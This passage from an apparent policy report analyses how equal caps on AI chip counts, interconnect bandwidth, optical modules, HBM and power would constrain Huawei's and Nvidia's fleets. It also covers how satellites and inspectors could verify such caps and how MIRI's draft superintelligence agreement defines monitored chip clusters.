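Measuring domains by computing power instead of chip count would change which companies the cap restricts. At a limit of 600 H100 equivalents per domain, Huawei could keep CloudMatrix 384 and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950, but Nvidia would have to shrink its Rubin rack. Google could connect only about 260 of its current TPUs, less than 3% of a full pod. American negotiators would therefore prefer to limit the number of chips, while Chinese negotiators would prefer to limit computing power.

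### Limiting total bandwidth

A country's total link bandwidth is easy to calculate from the number of chips and the speed of their links. The table shows what each country could own under a cap of one million terabytes per second if it used only one type of chip.

| | Link per chip | Chips allowed | H100e allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.4 TB/s | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Ascend 950 | 1.0 TB/s | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
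| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 TB/s | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.8 TB/s | 0.56 million | 4.9 million |

If both countries reached the cap, the United States would get five times as much computing power with the B300 as China would with the Ascend 950, and almost ten times as much with Rubin. Under this cap, Huawei would be better off with the older 910C.

As with memory, though, the cap would bind the American fleet first. Huawei's expected 2026 output has about 1.2 million TB/s of total link bandwidth, while Nvidia's has between 5 and 11 million, depending on how many of its chips are Rubins. A cap on each year's new chips set anywhere between 1.2 and 5 million TB/s would therefore restrict only Nvidia. Below 1.2 million, China would lose computing power too, but less than the United States for each unit of bandwidth given up.

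Both companies could also reduce the links on their chips, as Nvidia did for the H800. Huawei would probably find this harder to accept, because its strategy depends on making many weak chips work together. The total would also measure injection bandwidth, so it would overstate what the large Huawei and Google pods deliver.

### Limiting optical modules

Optical modules look convenient to count because many are separate parts that plug into chips' boards and switches. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912, or 18 per chip, while an Nvidia rack needs none for its scale-up network. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's system as entirely optical, but Epoch AI says copper connects the chips within each rack.

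A cap that covered whole data centres would also affect Nvidia, because large clusters use optics between racks. Liao and colleagues estimate that a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly a million optical modules, or 10 per chip. If Nvidia's B300 needed 10 per chip, it would need 4.4 per H100e, compared with about 23 for CloudMatrix. The United States would then still get about five times as much computing power from each module.

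Huawei has already shown two ways around such a cap. The first is UB-Mesh, which needs 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network of the same size. Liao and colleagues estimate that about 94% of its cables would be electrical. It is uncertain how closely the finished products follow this design, since Epoch AI lists the Atlas 950's network as optical.

The other is near-packaged optics, which Huawei is introducing with the Atlas 960E. Huawei places small optical engines within a few centimetres of the chips instead of plugging modules into the edge of the board, so signals travel only a short distance over copper before they are converted to light. The Atlas 960E uses 5,500 of these engines, each carrying 7.2 terabits per second, in place of 48,000 modules that each carry 0.8. Huawei says the change also saves power and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. TechNode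 gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 is more consistent with the engines' total capacity of 39,600 terabits per second, since that many modules would carry 38,400.

The network therefore has about the same capacity with just over a ninth as many parts. Under a cap of a million optical units, China could build Atlas 960E systems totaling about 84,000 H100e with ordinary modules, or 735,000 with the new engines. The agreement would do little except encourage Huawei to adopt a better technology sooner.

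Counting terabits per second instead of parts would close this loophole, because Huawei would gain nothing from packing the same capacity into fewer units. CloudMatrix 384 has about 9 terabits per second of optical capacity per H100e, if all its modules run at their rated 400 gigabits per second, and the Atlas 960E has about 10. But the new engines would be harder to inspect than ordinary modules, because the engines sit inside the machine, close to the chips, and can't simply be counted from the outside.

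## Caps on power

A power cap of the same number of megawatts for both countries would allow China much less computing capacity than the United States, because Huawei's machines use more electricity per operation, and the gap is growing. But the cap would have to be low to affect China at all, since China has plenty of electricity and few chips. Power is the easiest of the four properties to check from outside, because large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

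### What the meter covers

An agreement could count the power of the chips alone, of all the computing equipment in a data centre (IT power), or of the whole site including cooling. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the power of Nvidia's H100 chip at 700 watts and the rest of the server at about 575 watts per chip. Storage, network switches and other equipment add roughly 10% to that total, which brings IT power to about 1,400 watts per chip, twice the chip's own rating.

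Cooling and lighting use additional power. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by its IT power. According to *Integrated Design Principles*, from the American society of heating and cooling engineers (ASHRAE), liquid-cooled sites can reach a PUE of about 1.10, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. The table shows how many H100s would fit under a cap of 100 megawatts.

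| What counts toward the cap | Power per H100 | H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.70 kW | 143,000 |
| IT power | 1.40 kW | 71,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.1 | 1.54 kW | 65,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.5 | 2.10 kW | 48,000 |

A cap on chip power would favor China because it would exclude the power used by the optical links and switches that Huawei needs to connect so many chips. A cap on the power of a whole site would favor whichever country cools its machines more efficiently.

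Published designs for the same Nvidia rack differ widely in how many chips they support per megawatt. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts 1,152 chips in 5 megawatts, equivalent to about 23,000 in 100 megawatts. Nvidia's figure works out to 180 kilowatts per rack, the bottom of the range that Chu and colleagues give for the rack alone, so it seems to leave no power for cooling.

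The agreement would also have to specify whether the cap applies to installed capacity or average use. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that sites training AI models use more than 80% of their IT capacity on average, while ordinary cloud data centres use 50 to 60%. If the cap applied to average use, a country with a limit of 100 megawatts could install up to 125 megawatts of training equipment, or up to 200 megawatts if it ran the equipment at half capacity on average.

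### Why Ascend systems use more power

Including a share of the switches and other equipment, each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 1.46 kilowatts, and each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack draws about 2.01. An Ascend 910C therefore accounts for 72% as much power as a Blackwell chip but does only 31% as much arithmetic, so it needs 2.3 times as much power for the same work, as calculated earlier.

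Most of the penalty probably comes from the manufacturing process. Patel and colleagues found that the 910C's dies come from 7-nanometre production lines, which are older than those Nvidia uses. Newer processes make smaller transistors, which generally take less energy to switch, so a chip can do more operations with the same electricity.

The optical links between Huawei's chips also use a lot of power. According to Patel and Nishball, an Nvidia network switch uses 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 with optical modules. But the modules explain only a small part of Huawei's penalty. Chu and colleagues put an 800-gigabit module at 16 to 17 watts. A CloudMatrix has 6,912 modules that are half as fast. If each uses half as much power, together they draw about 57 kilowatts, or a tenth of the system's power. Without them, the penalty would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1. The extra switches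 also add to the network's power use, but SemiAnalysis hasn't published a separate figure for them outside its paid reports.

Huawei's new near-packaged optics will reduce power use only slightly. In the press release carried by newswit, Huawei says the optics save more than 550 kilowatts in a 4,096-chip Atlas 960E, or about 134 watts per chip. The claim is plausible. At Chu and colleagues' rate, the 48,000 ordinary modules that the optics replace would use about 770 to 820 kilowatts. The saving is therefore around 70%, the same share that Chu and colleagues expect from a similar change in Nvidia's switches. But each chip in Huawei's current Atlas 950 accounts for about 1,560 watts, so saving 134 watts would cut the total by less than 9%.

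### How the gap changes with each generation

The table compares the power ratings of successive systems, using 16-bit figures for the CloudMatrix and the GB200 and 8-bit figures for the newer systems.

| System | Power | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 559 kW | 303 | 1.84 |
| Atlas 950, one 64-chip cabinet | about 100 kW | 30 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 182 | 0.80 |
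| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 182 | 0.74 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 180–220 kW | 637 | 0.28–0.35 |

The Atlas 950 figure comes from Huawei's specifications, and the GB300 figure comes from Lenovo, which sells the rack and warns that its power draw can peak at up to 155 kilowatts. The GB300 rack counts as 182 H100e here and 160 in the table of interconnect designs because NVIDIA rates the chips in this rack slightly higher than those in its eight-chip servers. All the power figures are ratings or estimates, so real machines may use less.

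On these figures, Huawei's penalty grows from 2.3 times for the CloudMatrix against the GB200 to 4.5 times for the Atlas 950 against the GB300. Against Vera Rubin, it is 10 to 12 times. The Rubin comparison depends heavily on the number format, because Nvidia improved Rubin mainly at 8 and 4 bits. At 16 bits, the penalty would be only 4 to 5 times.

The Atlas 950 surprisingly needs more power per H100e than the system before it, but Huawei's rating for an eight-chip air-cooled server supports the figure. Huawei lists a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including 30 fan modules. One reason for the higher power per H100e is that the Ascend 950 has lower peak arithmetic performance than the 910C but faster memory and links, which also use power. The new chip can also work with 4-bit numbers, at 114 PFLOPS per cabinet, which H100e does not count.

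The penalty is smaller for generating text, which depends on memory bandwidth. An Atlas 950 cabinet has 256 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and draws about 100 kilowatts, while a Vera Rubin rack has 1,400 terabytes per second and draws 180 to 220 kilowatts. Nvidia's advantage per kilowatt is 2.5 to 3 times, instead of 10 to 12. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern in the older systems, where Huawei's used only 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity.

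Huawei hasn't published how much power the Atlas 960E uses. If its chips did twice as much arithmetic as the Ascend 950 without using more power, the system would need about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, roughly 5 times as much as Vera Rubin. Huawei would find this difficult, because it will make the new chip on the same process as the old one. If power doubled along with arithmetic, the system would still need around 10 times as much power per H100e as Vera Rubin, or more. Nvidia will also have newer machines by 2028.

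Owners of Nvidia chips can also save power through software. Chu and colleagues describe two standard power settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per chip. The higher setting raises the rack's power use by 20% but its performance by much less. Under a power cap, owners would have good reason to choose the lower setting and run more chips.

### Electricity in China and the United States

China had 4.16 terawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 3.89 terawatts. China therefore added about 270 gigawatts in ten months.

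Around 200 of those 270 gigawatts are solar and wind, which produce their full power only part of the time. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output between January and October, a third of the hours in that period and 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. The decline partly reflects the growing share of solar and wind, so it doesn't mean all the idle capacity is available for data centres.

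Still, AI chips need very little of this electricity. At the ratings above, the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, assuming the 950PR uses as much as the 950DT. With a PUE of 1.5, their sites would draw 3.5 gigawatts. According to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), China used 10,368 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,180 gigawatts. A year's worth of Ascend chips would increase that average by 0.3%. Even if the new power plants delivered only a fifth of their capacity on average, they would supply about 15 times what the chips need. Individual sites may still have to wait for a connection, but only a low power cap would stop China from making up for weak chips by running more of them.

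American companies have more trouble finding power. In 2024, Patel and Nishball reported that no single data-centre building could take the 150 megawatts needed for a new cluster of 100,000 H100s, and that Elon Musk's xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis because it lacked alternatives. Chu and colleagues say several cloud companies and AI labs run their chips at reduced power, partly because power is short. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to achieve only a quarter of the power they planned for giant data centres in proposals from 2021 to 2025. That quarter would still equal 8.4% of North America's electricity use. Some of the other projects may be speculative, so the shortfall doesn't directly measure how far the grid limits AI.

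There is also strong evidence that American companies are getting around the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site it tracks, in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November. Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and a site in Abilene had 824. Each figure exceeds San Diego's average electricity use.

Colossus 2 has turbines that generate electricity on site. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that by June 2026 the site's power equipment could support about 900 megawatts of computing. Companies with their own generators don't have to wait for the grid to supply all their power, though they need turbines and fuel. The power available to American AI fleets can therefore grow faster than the grid. A power cap would have to count electricity generated on site too, or a company could escape it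 by disconnecting from the grid.

### What an equal power cap would do

Suppose China and the United States accepted the same limit on the rated power of the AI systems each could add to its fleet in a year, and no other cap. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s (H100e), which implies that about a quarter of the chips are Rubins. At 200 kilowatts per Rubin rack and 135 per GB300 rack, all of them would need about 12.4 gigawatts. The table holds each company's mix of chips constant.

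| Power each fleet may add in a year | Ascend fleet adds | Nvidia fleet adds | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |
| 10 GW | 0.88 million H100e | 18.5 million H100e | 21 times |
| 5 GW | 0.88 million H100e | 9.3 million H100e | 11 times |
| 2 GW | 0.77 million H100e | 3.7 million H100e | 4.8 times |

Any cap between 2.3 and 12.4 gigawatts would restrict only the Nvidia fleet. China could accept a cap of 5 gigawatts without giving up any chips, even though its machines are much less efficient. A cap below 2.3 gigawatts would restrict both fleets, and lowering it by a further gigawatt would remove about 0.4 million H100e from the Ascend fleet and about 1.9 million from the Nvidia fleet.

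These are worldwide figures for Nvidia. If 78% of its new computing power went to the United States, the country's share in the first half of 2026, the new chips there would need almost 10 gigawatts. The cap's effect on the United States would depend on how much power American companies could find without it. If they could connect or generate only 8 gigawatts for new Nvidia chips in a year, a figure invented for illustration, a cap of 10 gigawatts would have no effect and a cap of 6 would reduce the power for new chips by 2 gigawatts.

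The cap would also change which chips companies bought. With 2 gigawatts, an American fleet that added only Vera Rubin racks would gain between 5.8 and 7.1 million H100e, instead of the 3.7 million in the table. Huawei has no comparable option, because the Atlas 950 delivers less compute per kilowatt than the machine it replaces. If Huawei built only the older 910C, it could fit almost 1.1 million H100e into 2 gigawatts, but those chips would need more HBM than it has. A power cap would therefore become more favourable to the United States over time, as long as Nvidia kept improving its chips' efficiency faster than Huawei did.

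### China's own efficiency rules

The Chinese government has already used energy-efficiency standards to influence which chips companies buy. In March 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's planning agency was advising companies to use chips that met these standards in new data centres, and that Nvidia's H20 didn't meet them. The newspaper also reported that officials weren't enforcing the standards strictly. Nvidia still supplied more than half of the AI cards sold in China that year.

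In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, after technology companies had complained about the cost of running them. Discouraging the H20 for inefficiency while subsidising power for less efficient Chinese chips makes little sense as energy policy, but it is consistent as industrial policy because both measures help Chinese chipmakers.

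How efficient a chip looks depends on the measure. The H20, with its reduced arithmetic and fast memory, does badly on operations per watt but much better on memory bandwidth per watt. Huawei's chips would also look better by memory bandwidth. Negotiators would have to choose between these measures if an agreement set a minimum efficiency for chips instead of capping total power.

### Seeing power from outside

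Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. A site of this size uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, a site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 megawatts, everything fits in a 12-metre container.

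The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open research project, an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to determine the limit precisely. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that tried to hide a larger one could probably succeed.

The amount of computing power below this limit depends on the machines:

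- CloudMatrix 384: 10,000 kW ÷ 559 kW × 303 H100e ≈ 5,400 H100e
- GB200 NVL72: 10,000 kW ÷ 145 kW × 182 H100e ≈ 12,500 H100e

This ignores cooling, which would lower both numbers. The difference is larger with newer machines, with about 3,000 H100e for the Atlas 950 and 29,000 to 35,000 for Vera Rubin. A site just small enough to escape notice could therefore hold about ten times as much American computing power as Chinese.

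Huawei would also find it hard to hide its largest systems. The 128 compute cabinets of the full Atlas 950 would draw about 12.8 megawatts even without the network cabinets, which is above the limit. The 1,024-chip version needs only 1.6 megawatts for its compute cabinets and could go unnoticed.

Outsiders can also estimate how much power a large site uses. Epoch AI checked Colossus 2 in three ways. A company filing indicated at least 830 megawatts for the AI servers, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850, and the power equipment could support about 900. The estimates differ by only 8%, which is close enough to catch a large breach of a power cap.

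Cooling is a much less reliable guide to a site's computing power than to its electrical power. With 900 megawatts, an owner could run Atlas 950 cabinets with the computing power of about 270,000 H100s, or Vera Rubin racks with that of around 3 million. Inspectors couldn't work out from the cooling which chips a site had, but if they were given a list, they could check whether the cooling matched it.

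Inspectors would also have to pick out the AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably undercounts those in China. Many of these do ordinary computing, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Electricity records can help, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand, foreign inspectors would need the cooperation of local utilities, and a site that generated all its own power wouldn't appear in the utilities' records.

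## Which combinations of caps constrain each side most

If China and the United States accepted the same caps on the AI hardware each could add in a year, high caps would restrict only the United States. Low caps would restrict both and would usually leave China with less computing power, because its chips need more memory and electricity for each operation. A freeze or an equal percentage cut would spread the losses differently, and the outcome would depend a lot on how negotiators measured each country's starting point.

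### The inputs

We can apply the binding rule to whole fleets by treating a year of Huawei's Ascend production as one fleet and a year of Nvidia's production as the other.

| | Ascend 2026 | Nvidia 2026 | Ascend 2028 | Nvidia 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output without caps | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | 1 million H100e | 100 million H100e |
| HBM per million H100e | 98 PB | 70 PB | 285 PB | 31 PB |
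| Power per million H100e | 2.6 GW | 0.54 GW | 2.5 GW | 0.31 GW |
| Link bandwidth per million H100e | 1.4 million TB/s | 0.3 million TB/s | 1.1 million TB/s | 0.2 million TB/s |

The output figures are rounded estimates from Epoch AI. The other rows follow from the chip and system data in the sections on memory, interconnect and power. Caps apply to yearly additions. Power means the rated power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Each fleet keeps the same mix of chips as it shrinks.

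Huawei's 2026 output includes the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, and chips built with stockpiled or smuggled memory. For 2028, the calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 960 and has only Chinese-made HBM. Huawei hasn't published the 960's power use, so 2.5 gigawatts is the middle of a range from 1.6 to 3.4. The calculation also assumes that Rubin Ultra is as efficient as Vera Rubin.

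Memory limits Huawei's supply in both years. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and thought a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000, so Huawei should run out of memory before logic dies.

Real sites give a rough check on the power figures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. It uses about 18% as much electricity, or roughly 2.6 times as much per H100e. That is close to the penalty for the CloudMatrix 384, which uses the same 910C chips as much of Horinger. The penalty in the table is larger because newer chips have widened the gap. Epoch AI expects a Horinger building planned for 2028, with 950DT chips, to add about 37,000 H100e and use 135 megawatts. At 3.6 kilowatts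 per H100e, it would be even less efficient than Huawei's ratings for the Atlas 950 suggest.

### Equal national caps

If each country could add at most 5 million H100e a year, Nvidia's 2026 production would fall by 78%, while Huawei could increase its production more than fivefold before reaching the cap. By 2028, Nvidia would lose 95% of its expected output, and Huawei would still use only a fifth of its allowance.

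An equal cap on arithmetic would not constrain Huawei in 2026 unless it were below 0.88 million H100e, a level that would already cut Nvidia's production by 96%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and projects 2% in 2027.

A national cap would cover more than these two companies. Google's TPUs would also count toward the American total. At the rate Epoch AI reports for the third quarter of 2026, TPUs alone would use up an allowance of 5 million H100e in seven and a half months. The American government would have to decide how to divide the allowance between Google and Nvidia's customers.

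China's total would include imported Nvidia chips, and nobody knows how many there will be. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that an American export rule from January would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of 2.3 million if the government approved every type of chip the rule allows. An H200 counts as one H100e. Sales seem to have fallen instead. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a collapse in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. But even 2.3 million H100e of imports plus Huawei's output would total only 3.2 million, which is still below the cap.

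Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A cap on chips located in China would not cover any of this capacity. If the agreement counted chips by their owner's nationality, chips that an American cloud company rented to Chinese customers would count toward the American cap, and the company might well stop renting them out.

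### A freeze at present levels

If a freeze held yearly production at the 2026 level, Nvidia would lose far more growth than Huawei by 2028 in absolute terms. It is less clear which company would lose more proportionally, because that depends on which of Huawei's chips count toward the 2026 level.

| | Output in 2026 | Expected in 2028 | Lost in 2028 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 77 million H100e | 77% |
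| Huawei, all chips in 2026 | 0.88 million H100e | 1 million H100e | 0.12 million H100e | 12% |
| Huawei, Chinese-made HBM only | 0.12 million H100e | 1 million H100e | 0.88 million H100e | 88% |

In the second row, the freeze constrains Huawei very little because its stockpile of foreign memory makes 2026 an unusually good year. Huawei might not even reach the frozen level in 2027.

The third row counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM in both years, as an agreement might if it excluded chips built with illegally imported parts from the starting level. Huawei would then lose a larger share of its growth than Nvidia, so this accounting rule alone could turn the freeze from a good deal for China into a bad one. The amount of growth Huawei lost would still be less than one eightieth of the amount Nvidia lost.

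Governments could also freeze the total computing power that each country holds. With a world total of 20 million H100e, the United States would keep about 14 million and China about 2 million, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Without a freeze the ratio would probably grow, since the United States has a larger share of new computing power than of the existing total. A freeze would therefore keep China from falling further behind but also prevent it from catching up.

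The choice of which property to cap matters because owners could still replace old chips with new ones. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so newer systems evidently do more agent work per operation. If a cap froze only computing power, both countries could keep increasing their capacity to run agents by replacing chips.

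Under a freeze on power, replacing old racks with new ones would favor the United States, because Nvidia's newest racks do more arithmetic per kilowatt than the ones they replace, while Huawei's do less.

A freeze also needs a reliable count of what each side holds today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2026, while Epoch's ownership data gave about 20 million a few months later. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the ownership data attribute 1.12 million chips to China and three times as many, 3.36 million, to other owners, some of them unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

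Power is at least as hard to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, but notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. These totals also include ordinary data centres. If China could use all 24 gigawatts for AI, Huawei would need about ten years at its 2026 production rate to make enough chips to fill them, so a freeze at that level would hardly constrain China.

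### Equal percentage cuts

If an agreement made each country halve its total chips, memory, interconnect or power, a country with only one type of machine would lose half its computing power whichever of the four was capped. A country with several types could lose less by switching off the machines that provide the least computing power per unit of the capped resource.

China's fleet is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips make up about a third of the fleet's computing power. Nvidia also sold China weakened chips legally, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's sales from February 2024 to April 2025. The American fleet is also mixed, with several generations of Nvidia chips as well as TPUs.

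The table shows what would remain after a 50% cut in either power or HBM. In the mixed fleets, each type initially provides half the compute.

| Fleet | Left after halving power | Left after halving HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Only CloudMatrix 384 | 50% | 50% |
| CloudMatrix 384 and H100 | 56% | 63% |
| H100 and GB300 | 62% | 57% |

In the second fleet, a million H100e of Huawei systems would use 1.84 gigawatts and a million H100s would use 1.40, for a total of 3.24. To halve that, the owner could switch off 880,000 H100e of Huawei systems, which would save 1.62 gigawatts and leave 1.12 million of the original 2 million H100e, or 56%. Switching off Huawei systems first helps more with an HBM cap, because the 910C has 162 gigabytes per H100e and the H100 has only 80.

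The Chinese mix does better than the American one if the cut applies to HBM, and worse if it applies to power. The differences are small, and the true mixes are more complicated than half and half. China's H20s, for example, have 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic. Under an HBM cut, an owner trying only to keep the most H100e would switch them off first, even though they generate text well. For the same reason, the American owner would switch off new GB300s before old H100s. Real owners would probably accept a lower H100e total to keep their better machines.

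Horinger could face the same odd choice. Epoch AI expects the site to have 141,000 H100 equivalents and 351 megawatts of power by 2028. Closing the new 950DT building would cut electric power by 38% but computing capacity by only 26%, so on paper the newest building should close first.

Undeclared chips would give a country a much bigger advantage. Suppose China has 2 million H100e, including the 660,000 smuggled ones in Epoch AI's median estimate, and declares only the rest. After a 50% cut to the declared chips, it would still have 1.33 million, or 67% of its real total. A country could also buy cheap, inefficient machines before the count and then retire them to meet its target. Basing the cut on a count from a past date would prevent that, but records for past dates are even less complete.

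### How a real draft draws the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors AI chips. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may own, but it requires monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

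Each limit allows a different number of chips to stay outside monitoring:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Allowed by memory | Allowed by computing power | H100e outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 8 | 31 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 13 | 31 | 6.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 10 | 20 | 7.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300, 8-bit count | 288 GB | 4 | 7 | 9.1 |
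| Nvidia B300, 4-bit count | 288 GB | 4 | 4 | 13.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit count | 288 GB | 4 | 1 | 8.8 |

A group of 144-gigabyte 950DTs reaches the memory limit long before the computing limit. Eight of them have 1,152 gigabytes and only a quarter of the computing power the draft allows, but a ninth would take the group over the 1,280-gigabyte limit. Four B300s also have 1,152 gigabytes, but they count as 9.1 H100e at 8 bits, or 10.1 for the slightly faster version in Nvidia's racks. At 4 bits they count as 13.7, and a fifth chip would exceed both limits. Rubin is fast enough to reach the computing limit first, and at 8 bits a second chip would exceed it.

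The draft defines computing power by TPP and excludes the zero-skipping mode, which avoids one of the disputes in the section on arithmetic. It doesn't specify a number format, so the B300's count is unresolved.

The memory limit makes the rule stricter for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. Without it, 31 Ascend 950DTs or seven B300s, each group totaling almost 16 H100e, could stay outside monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters less than operations per second, but they included the limit to stop a developer from spreading one training run across many small clusters. That seems a good reason, since a small cluster with a lot of memory can hold a large model even if it trains slowly.

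The difference matters because chips come in servers of eight. An Ascend server with eight 950DTs is just below the memory limit, so a Chinese company could keep one without monitoring. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes and 18 H100e, which is over both limits. The draft would therefore be stricter on Huawei per unit of computing power, but more lenient for a buyer who needed only one server.

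### When chips count together

The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The bandwidth figure isn't a cap, and it doesn't affect eight chips in one server, which are already counted together because they are in the same place.

The threshold of 25 gigabits per second matters only for servers in different places, and it is very low by data-centre standards. It equals about 3 gigabytes per second, while a single H800 can send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centres. Owners who used slower links to evade the rule would still have to avoid the third condition, which covers any chips that share work. Differences between Huawei's and Nvidia's networks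 therefore don't matter under this draft.

The cluster limits have to work together with limits on training. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their 8-bit peak, would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Under the same conditions, eight Ascend 950DTs would take almost eight years to reach the second threshold, and four B300s would take three and a half years.

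At 4 bits, however, the four B300s could reach the banned level in about 14 months. TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, but the training limit counts both in full. Training a model entirely at 4 bits and half of peak speed would be difficult, so 14 months is optimistic. Still, the draft would let a developer reach the banned level sooner than its two-year calculation suggests.

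### Four packages of caps

An agreement that limited national totals would need to cap several properties at once. The table applies four packages of equal caps to the yearly output of both fleets. The first package sets every cap high, the next two each lower one cap, and the last sets every cap low. "Unused" is the slack under each cap as a share of that cap, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Caps on yearly additions | Fleet | Binding cap and output, 2026 | Unused, 2026 | Binding cap and output, 2028 | Unused, 2028 |
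|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million H100e, 1,000 PB, 10 GW | Ascend | None, 0.88 million H100e | Arithmetic 80%, HBM 90%, power 75% | None, 1 million H100e | Arithmetic 80%, HBM 70%, power 75% |
| | Nvidia | Arithmetic, 5 million H100e | HBM 65%, power 75% | Arithmetic, 5 million H100e | HBM 85%, power 85% |
| 5 million H100e, 100 PB, 10 GW | Ascend | None, 0.88 million H100e | Arithmetic 80%, HBM 15%, power 75% | HBM, 0.35 million H100e | Arithmetic 95%, power 90% |
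| | Nvidia | HBM, 1.4 million H100e | Arithmetic 70%, power 90% | HBM, 3.2 million H100e | Arithmetic 35%, power 90% |
| 5 million H100e, 1,000 PB, 1 GW | Ascend | Power, 0.38 million H100e | Arithmetic 90%, HBM 95% | Power, 0.40 million H100e | Arithmetic 90%, HBM 90% |
| | Nvidia | Power, 1.9 million H100e | Arithmetic 65%, HBM 85% | Power, 3.2 million H100e | Arithmetic 35%, HBM 90% |
| 1 million H100e, 100 PB, 2 GW | Ascend | Power, 0.77 million H100e | Arithmetic 25%, HBM 25% | HBM, 0.35 million H100e | Arithmetic 65%, power 55% |
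| | Nvidia | Arithmetic, 1 million H100e | HBM 30%, power 75% | Arithmetic, 1 million H100e | HBM 70%, power 85% |

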